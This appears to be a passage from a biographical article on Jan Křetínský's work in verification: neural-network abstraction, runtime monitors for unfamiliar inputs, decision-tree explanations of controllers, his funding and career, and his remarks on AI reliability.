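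### Neural networks: making them smaller

Around 2020 Křetínský's group also began to verify machine-learned systems, partly with the carmaker Audi. For a neural network that classifies images, researchers usually want to verify that it is *robust*, meaning that an image keeps its label whenever each pixel changes by at most δ. Tools can prove this for small networks but struggle with large ones.

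*DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) applies a classic technique, abstraction, to neural networks by analysing a smaller network that behaves similarly. In a program, one can merge states whose variables have similar values, but a neuron has no such inner structure. *DeepAbstract* therefore feeds a set of images into the network and records each neuron's outputs. A clustering algorithm then groups neurons in the same layer that have similar outputs across the images. One neuron from each group is kept, and the outgoing weights of the others are added to its own. For example, if two neurons output 0.80 and 0.82, and the next layer multiplies these by 2 and 3, their combined contribution is 4.06. Keeping only the first neuron, with weight 5, gives 4.00.

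They tested this on networks that recognise handwritten digits. They could remove 61.7 per cent of the neurons from a network with six layers of 1,000 neurons while accuracy fell by 0.01 percentage points, but only 5.7 per cent from one with six layers of 50. The verification tool DeepPoly had not finished with the large network after an hour, but it finished with the reduced version in less than 21 minutes.

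That proof applies to the smaller network, which is enough if an engineer uses that network in place of the original. Transferring the proof to the original requires allowing for the difference between each removed neuron and its replacement. DeepPoly computes a range for every output, and the image is robust if the range of the correct label lies above all the others. Allowing for the differences widens the ranges, so they may overlap.

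DeepPoly alone proved a network with six layers of 300 neurons robust for 197 of 200 images in 48 minutes. With 14.7 per cent of the neurons removed, the whole procedure took 36 minutes, a quarter less, and succeeded for 195 images. With 18.1 per cent removed, only 63 proofs carried over to the original network. With 19.4 per cent removed, none did, although DeepPoly had proved the smaller network robust for 196 images.

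Chau, Křetínský and Mohr (2023), in *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks*, made the merging more flexible. If one neuron always outputs exactly twice as much as another, their lists are far apart and clustering misses the connection. Their tool, LiNNA, replaces a neuron with a linear combination of several others, which in this example is simply twice the other neuron. It keeps the neurons whose outputs vary most and calculates the best coefficients for replacing the rest. In networks with 400 or more neurons, it could remove 80 per cent of them without a significant loss of accuracy. It typically took two to three seconds, compared with three to forty minutes for DeepAbstract. LiNNA can also restore individual neurons when the smaller network mislabels an image. Removing many neurons and then restoring some worked better than removing fewer from the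 start.

Chau and colleagues did not connect LiNNA to a verification tool, and they call their proven bound on the error "still not very practical". The bound is b(1 − a^(L−1))/(1 − a), where L is the number of layers, a depends mainly on the size of the weights, and b also depends on how well the combinations fit. With a = 10 and six layers, the bound is more than 11,000 times b. The errors they measured on new images were mostly smaller than on the images used to build the abstraction, but these measurements do not guarantee that the error will be small on other images.

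Other researchers have taken up the subject. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that clustering by output works poorly for networks with sigmoid or tanh neurons, whose outputs always fall within a fixed range. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) reports work in progress on proofs that a separate program can check. One part of such a proof shows that the small network meets the requirement, and the other shows that its behaviour covers everything the original can do.

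### Monitors: a warning instead of a proof

Even a proof of robustness covers only inputs close to known ones. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) considers how a network trained on traffic signs in Nevada will respond to a European sign or a billboard showing an elephant. A runtime monitor observes the network in use, for instance by tracking its neurons' outputs, and raises an alarm if these don't resemble the outputs for familiar data. Křetínský had been developing such monitors with Vahid Hashemi of Audi and others since 2021.

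A monitor's settings, above all its alarm threshold, have to be tuned for each network, and Monitizer does this automatically. For example, a user can ask for the best detection of blurred images, provided that the monitor still accepts at least 70 per cent of familiar images. The tool includes 19 monitors from the literature, 9 datasets and 15 networks, and reports results separately for different kinds of unfamiliar input, such as noise, rotation or unknown objects.

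The monitors' performance varied widely with the type of unfamiliar image, which an average would hide. The tests used a network for handwritten digits and a scale on which 100 means perfect separation of familiar and unfamiliar images and 50 is no better than guessing. GradNorm was the best at noisy images, with 89, but scored 0 when the colours were inverted because it consistently took the inverted images for the more familiar ones. Another monitor, MDS, scored 100 on inverted images but only 62 on noisy ones. Tuning also involved a trade-off. After one round of optimisation, a monitor from Křetínský's group detected foreign images best of the four compared, but it recognised only about 70 per cent of the familiar images as familiar.

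Azeem and colleagues say they turned to monitors because verification does not scale to neural networks of practical size. Monitoring takes little computation and works on industrial networks, but an alarm indicates only a possible problem, and the absence of an alarm does not prove that the network's answer is safe.

### The Munich group and its funding

Křetínský often recruited doctoral students from among his master's students in Munich. Meggendorfer, Weininger, Stefanie Mohr and Sabine Rieder all wrote their master's theses with him, according to his page at the Technical University of Munich. Mohr's thesis led to DeepAbstract. Pranav Ashok, the first author of DeepAbstract, finished his doctorate on learning and controllers in 2021 and went to the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems. Meggendorfer finished the same year with a thesis on MDPs and went to IST Austria. Weininger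 worked on stochastic games from 2018, and Rieder began a doctorate jointly with Audi in 2021. By early 2023, Křetínský had supervised ten doctoral students, three of whom had defended their theses. He and some of these students also worked on representing controllers as decision trees to make them readable.

Most of the money came from the German Research Foundation (DFG):

| Project | Funder | Years | Křetínský's funding |
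|---|---|---|---|
| Verified Model Checkers | DFG | 2017–2022 | €264,000 share |
| Statistical Unbounded Verification | DFG | 2018–2022 | €313,000 |
| Continuous Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems | DFG | 2019–2023 | two doctoral posts in a €5.5 million programme |
| Group-by Objectives in Probabilistic Verification | DFG | 2020–2023 | €620,000 |
| Verified AI | Audi | 2021–2024 | one doctoral post and €58,000 |

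The Audi project, on driver assistance and automated driving, was part of Hi-Drive, a larger project funded by the European Union. Křetínský also applied to the European Research Council for a Starting Grant. His curriculum vitae from this period lists a score of "A", which meant that the council recommended funding the proposal if there was enough money.

He also helped bring the two fields together by organising events. From 2017 to 2023 he chaired or co-chaired LiVe, a workshop on learning in verification, and in 2018 he co-organised a seminar on machine learning and model checking at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German conference centre for computer science. He was general chair of the 2022 meeting in Munich of ETAPS, a group of European conferences on software theory and practice.

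## Return to Brno: explainable controllers and the European grant, since 2023

In an interview with Fojtů (2018), *Informatik z Muni se vydal do Mnichova. Je mezi top výzkumníky*, Křetínský did not rule out leaving Munich for Brno. His father had helped to found the Faculty of Informatics there, and he could imagine helping it develop further. He had considered offers from universities even better known than TUM, but had learned that a university's name was not everything. He complained that some of the most prestigious British universities attracted people with their names but gave them poor pay and working conditions.

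In March 2022 he lectured on LTL model checking at the Brno faculty as part of the procedure for a full professorship, which he obtained that year. In May the university announced that he would receive its MUNI Award in Science and Humanities, a grant meant to bring successful researchers to Brno and keep them there. He was the fourth person to receive it, according to Magazín M's *MASH programme attracts three researchers to Masaryk*. His curriculum vitae, published by Masaryk University, lists the grant as 25 million Czech crowns (roughly one million euros) for 2023 to 2028. The end date has since moved to June 2032, according to Masaryk University's *MUNI Award in Science and Humanities*.

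He started in Brno in 2023. In Magazín M's *MU will host its 15th ERC grant*, he says he moved for his family and because the award let him bring part of his German team and continue the same research. The rest of the team stayed in Munich, and the two groups together form the LiVe Lab. LiVe stands for Learning in Verification and is also the name of his workshop. The lab uses machine learning to improve verification and develops methods for making systems with AI components safe. Its applications include robotics, autonomous driving and biochemical systems, according to Masaryk University's *Learning in Verification Laboratory (LiVe Lab)*.

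In 2024 the Neuron Foundation, a Czech charity that supports science, gave him its award for promising scientists in computer science, which comes with 500,000 crowns. In a short interview in the foundation's *Science is Beautiful!*, he says he is happiest when something he has worked on for a while, without success and against everyone's advice, turns out to be a breakthrough.

### The European grant

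In December 2024 Křetínský won a Consolidator Grant from the European Research Council (ERC), which funds researchers who finished their doctorates seven to twelve years earlier. The council chose 328 of 2,313 applicants, about 14 per cent, and gave them €678 million, an average of about €2.1 million each. Ten projects were Czech, and his was the only one at Masaryk University, according to the Czech Academy of Sciences' *Four CAS projects get ERC Consolidator Grants*. The university named him a MUNI Scientist in 2025 for winning the grant.

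The project, Intelligence-Oriented Verification and Controller Synthesis (InOVationCS), runs from June 2025 to May 2030. Chip makers have verified hardware on an industrial scale since the 1990s, and software verification is becoming standard where failures are dangerous. Automatic verification and synthesis of controllers have not reached that stage, according to Masaryk University's *Intelligence-Oriented Verification&Controller Synthesis*. The long-standing obstacle is that the algorithms are too slow for large systems. Machine learning can handle large systems, but it produces components that are hard to verify and explain.

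Křetínský wants to use learning to address both obstacles. A verification algorithm designed by people runs in much the same way on any system. He told Magazín M that he would like an AI to first try to identify the structure of a particular system, then adapt the algorithm or design a new one for it. Real systems and requirements have such structure because a human or artificial intelligence produced them, so they are not random. SemML 2.0, which reads structure from the formulas in an automaton's states, is one of the project's first results.

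The other half of the plan is explainability. *Trustworthy smart systems*, the project's entry in the European Union's research database CORDIS, lists controllers "transparent enough to be trusted" among the goals and describes explainability as a way of giving the learning algorithms more information.

Since June 2025 Křetínský has also been responsible for Masaryk University's part in RobustifAI, a three-year European project that combines neural networks with symbolic techniques to make generative AI more robust. The University of Liverpool coordinates the project, and its 18 partners share a budget of about €9 million, according to CORDIS.

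### From tables to trees

Synthesis usually produces a controller as a table that lists the action to take in each state. Such tables grow quickly because a state is a combination of values. A robot on a floor of 100 by 100 squares can be in 10,000 states. If the model also tracks battery charge in 100 steps, there are a million states.

Nobody can inspect a table of that length, and it may not fit into the memory of a small device. In *dtControl 2+ε*, Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026) add that engineers are reluctant to use a controller they cannot understand, because they could not maintain or certify it. Understanding the controller also helps engineers check the model, since absurd behaviour may mean that they described the system wrongly.

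A decision tree replaces the rows with yes-or-no questions about the state, such as "is x at most 2?". The controller starts at the top, follows the answers down and takes the action it finds at the end. The usual algorithm builds the tree from the table as follows:

1. If all the states have the same action, it makes an end point, called a leaf, with that action.
2. Otherwise it tries out the available questions, or *predicates*, and picks the one that separates the actions best.
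3. It splits the table into the "yes" states and the "no" states and does the same with each part.

The standard measure for the second step is entropy, −Σ p·log₂ p, where p is the share of each action in a group. It is 0 if all the states in the group have the same action and 1 if the group is split evenly between two actions. Suppose the table assigns "up" to four squares and "right" to four others. Asking "is y at most 2?" puts three "up" and one "right" in one group and the reverse in the other, so each group has an entropy of 0.81. If "is x at most 2?" separates the two actions completely, both groups have an entropy of 0. The algorithm then picks that question, and the finished tree has three nodes (one question and two leaves).

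This procedure looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a smaller tree. Finding the smallest tree is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases.

Křetínský has worked on such trees since 2015, when he published *Counterexample Explanation by Learning Small Strategies in Markov Decision Processes* with Brázdil, Chatterjee and others. They simulated the system under a good controller and counted how often each state occurred. They then built the tree mainly around the frequent states and left out those the simulations never visited. This kept the tree small, but a state they left out could still matter. If the tree was too inaccurate, they had to search by hand for other settings and start again. The method also worked only when the goal was to reach certain states.

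The next tools, dtControl (2020) and dtControl 2.0 (2021), avoided this risk by representing the controller exactly. Decision trees in machine learning normally tolerate some errors, but a single wrong action can crash a robot. Křetínský wrote both tools with Pranav Ashok, Maximilian Weininger and others. In dtControl 2.0, a human expert could also suggest the form of the questions in the tree. Křetínský told Petrovičová that, while still in Munich, the group tried out its work on explaining controllers with a robotic arm that moved goods in a warehouse.

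However, exact trees must include every exception, and for large systems they are often too big to read. In July 2026 the group released dtControl 2+ε, which lets the user specify how much performance the controller may lose in exchange for a smaller tree.

### A robot on a hillside

Kinská and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a robot that must cross a hillside grid to reach a place in need of repair without hitting an obstacle. The robot can move in four directions, but one time in ten it slides south instead. The optimal controller is a table with dozens of rows, and the exact tree from dtControl 2 has 33 nodes.

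Many of those nodes deal with decisions that have no effect. The new tool first removes four kinds of states from the table:

- states the robot never reaches, such as those in the column x = 0 under the optimal controller;
- states in which every available action is allowed;
- states from which the best and the worst possible controller do equally well, or differ by less than the permitted loss;
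- states from which the robot is certain to arrive at one particular later state whatever it does.

Such reductions shrink the tree to 21 nodes, and the controller is still optimal. If the user accepts a loss of 0.001 in the probability of success, five nodes are enough. With these two questions and three leaves, the robot goes up to the top edge, then right to the edge, then down. This is slightly worse than the optimum because the robot sometimes goes up where moving right would be safer, and it may then slide into an obstacle.

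Reducing the tree from 21 nodes to five requires risky simplifications. The tool may stop splitting a group before all its states agree on an action, and choose one by a vote weighted by the states' importance. It also prunes the finished tree. For each question that leads directly to two leaves, it tries substituting a single leaf. It keeps the substitution that does the least harm, and repeats the process until any further substitution would do too much.

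None of this guarantees that the loss stays within ε, so the tool uses the model checker Storm to compute how well the robot does with the resulting tree. If the loss exceeds ε, the tool builds the tree again with less early stopping. It first allows an entropy of up to 0.5 in a leaf and lowers this limit by 0.1 each time. If it needs a sixth attempt, the limit is zero, and it stops splitting a leaf only when the states in it agree. The 2015 method lacked this automatic check.

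The tool can also build a smaller tree when it is given every good action for a state instead of just one. For example, a robot may be in either of two neighbouring squares, with one exit to the left of the left square and another to the right of the right square. An optimal table might send the robot to the nearer exit from each square, which takes a tree of three nodes. But going right from both squares also works and takes only one node.

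If the tool allowed all the optimal actions, though, the robot might never reach the goal. From the left square, going right has value 1 because the robot can still leave from the right square, and going left from the right square has value 1 for the same reason. A controller that always chooses these two actions sends the robot back and forth forever. The tool therefore allows an optimal action only if it brings the robot closer to the goal with some probability. Where all the actions are equally good, it also allows a random choice among them, which gets the robot out of the two squares with probability 1.

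### How small the trees get

Kinská and colleagues tested the tool on 38 models, most of them with 40,000 to 500,000 states. It always produced a smaller tree than dtControl 2, and on 12 models the tree was less than a hundredth of the size. They discuss three models in detail (sizes in nodes):

| Model | dtControl 2 | dtNESt | dtControl 2+ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five processes competing for a resource | 171,373 | – | 1 |
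| Two stations sending on a shared line | 125 | 25 | 5 |
| Ten processes passing tokens | 1,317 | 719 | 0 |

The choices hardly matter in the first and third models, whose results look the most impressive. In the third, the processes end up with a single token with probability 1 whatever order they act in, so the controller has nothing to decide. In the first, the best achievable probability is 1 in every reachable state, and one simple rule is enough. Finding this out is useful, and dtControl 2 could not do it, but the tool has not condensed a complicated strategy in either case.

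The second model is a better test because the controller's choices affect how long the two stations need to deliver their messages. With five nodes, the controller checks whether station 1 is starting or transmitting. If so, it lets station 1 finish when the line is free of collisions and otherwise triggers collision detection. If station 1 is waiting or done, it lets station 2 finish. With a permitted loss of 0.01 instead of a millionth, the part about collisions disappears and three nodes remain.

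The strongest competitor was dtNESt, a 2025 tool that Křetínský also co-wrote. It takes a tree from dtControl 2 and repeatedly searches for smaller replacements for parts of it. The trees from dtControl 2+ε were at most half the size of dtNESt's on 23 of the 38 models, and about a tenth or less on 10 of them. This comparison uses the smallest tree from twelve configurations of the new tool, so a user would have to run all twelve to get the same result. DtNESt had to represent the controller without loss, because it mostly failed with internal errors when some loss was allowed. The two methods could also be combined by using dtNESt's search to shrink the new tool's trees further.

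Kinská and colleagues consider a tree with at most 15 nodes small enough to explain a controller. The tool found such a tree for 15 models with no loss, for 28 with a loss of up to a millionth and for 30 with a loss of up to 0.01. Numerical problems may explain part of the increase from 15 to 28, because they kept the tool from handling some models without any loss. With a loss of up to 0.01, 18 models needed only a single node.

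Whether such a loss is acceptable depends on the system. Křetínský told Fojtů that an aircraft gets its certificate only if the risk of a technical failure is below one in a billion. The hillside robot's allowance of 0.001 is a million times that limit.

Kinská and colleagues point out that how easy a tree is to understand depends on the complexity of its predicates as well as its size. "Is y at most 0?" is easy to picture, but the tool can also use predicates that add up several variables with different weights, and one of these may be harder to grasp than five simple ones. The tool also takes predicates from the conditions that engineers wrote into the model, which should at least be familiar to them. The experiments measured size and running time, but did not test whether people understood the trees.

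In states that the tree doesn't cover, the controller may also pick an action at random. The guarantee still holds, but someone watching the robot may see moves that the tree doesn't explain.

For requirements in LTL, the controller needs a memory of what has happened so far, which the tool supplies as an automaton alongside the tree. This automaton can be as hard to read as the table. Kinská and colleagues suggest that semantic labelling, which SemML also uses, could help.

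### Statements on AI

Křetínský's public comments on AI are mostly about reliability. In January 2018 he told Fojtů that modern programs are far too complex for people to check properly unaided, and that absolute safety is impossible because any hardware can break. The aim is to make failure so unlikely that people can regard the system as safe. His example was again the aircraft, where a second computer does the same work as the first, a third decides if they disagree, a fourth is on standby, and the whole set is duplicated.

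In his interview with Petrovičová around spring 2022, Křetínský said that industry's growing use of AI creates a need to ensure its quality. He thought this required classical theory, including verification, as well as machine learning techniques. He was more sceptical about explainable AI, which he called "extremely vague at the conceptual level". He said the European Union might have rules on what companies must do, but even the world's leading firms were unsure what it all meant. He thought universities would have to develop a basic understanding before anyone could build concrete applications. He also said that guaranteed safety for self-driving cars was still in the future.

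He also regretted how long industry takes to adopt advances in theory. He said companies used academic tools when they had a contract with a university but did not adopt them on their own.

After winning the ERC grant, Křetínský told Magazín M that AI subsystems are unreliable and very hard to analyse and verify, because their structure is complex and people often do not understand it. His own project faces the same problem, since it uses AI where reliability matters most. He described existing algorithms as slow but well tested, and AI as fast and full of ideas but erratic.

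In the same interview he said that anyone who wants to use AI more safely must either keep to simpler systems or limit what the AI may do. An AI that is free to minimise a car's fuel consumption will drive more economically than any human, but nobody can guarantee that it will drive safely. Limiting the AI makes that guarantee possible, but the car uses more fuel.

He also wants documentation, so that after an accident "we can say why the car decided the way it did" and show that the decision was right. A short decision tree would help explain the decision, because the answers along one path give the reason for the action. To show that the decision was right, an investigator would also have to know whether the model matched the situation on the road.

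In these interviews and in the Neuron Foundation's yearbook, Křetínský does not discuss catastrophic risks from AI or advocate any particular AI policy.
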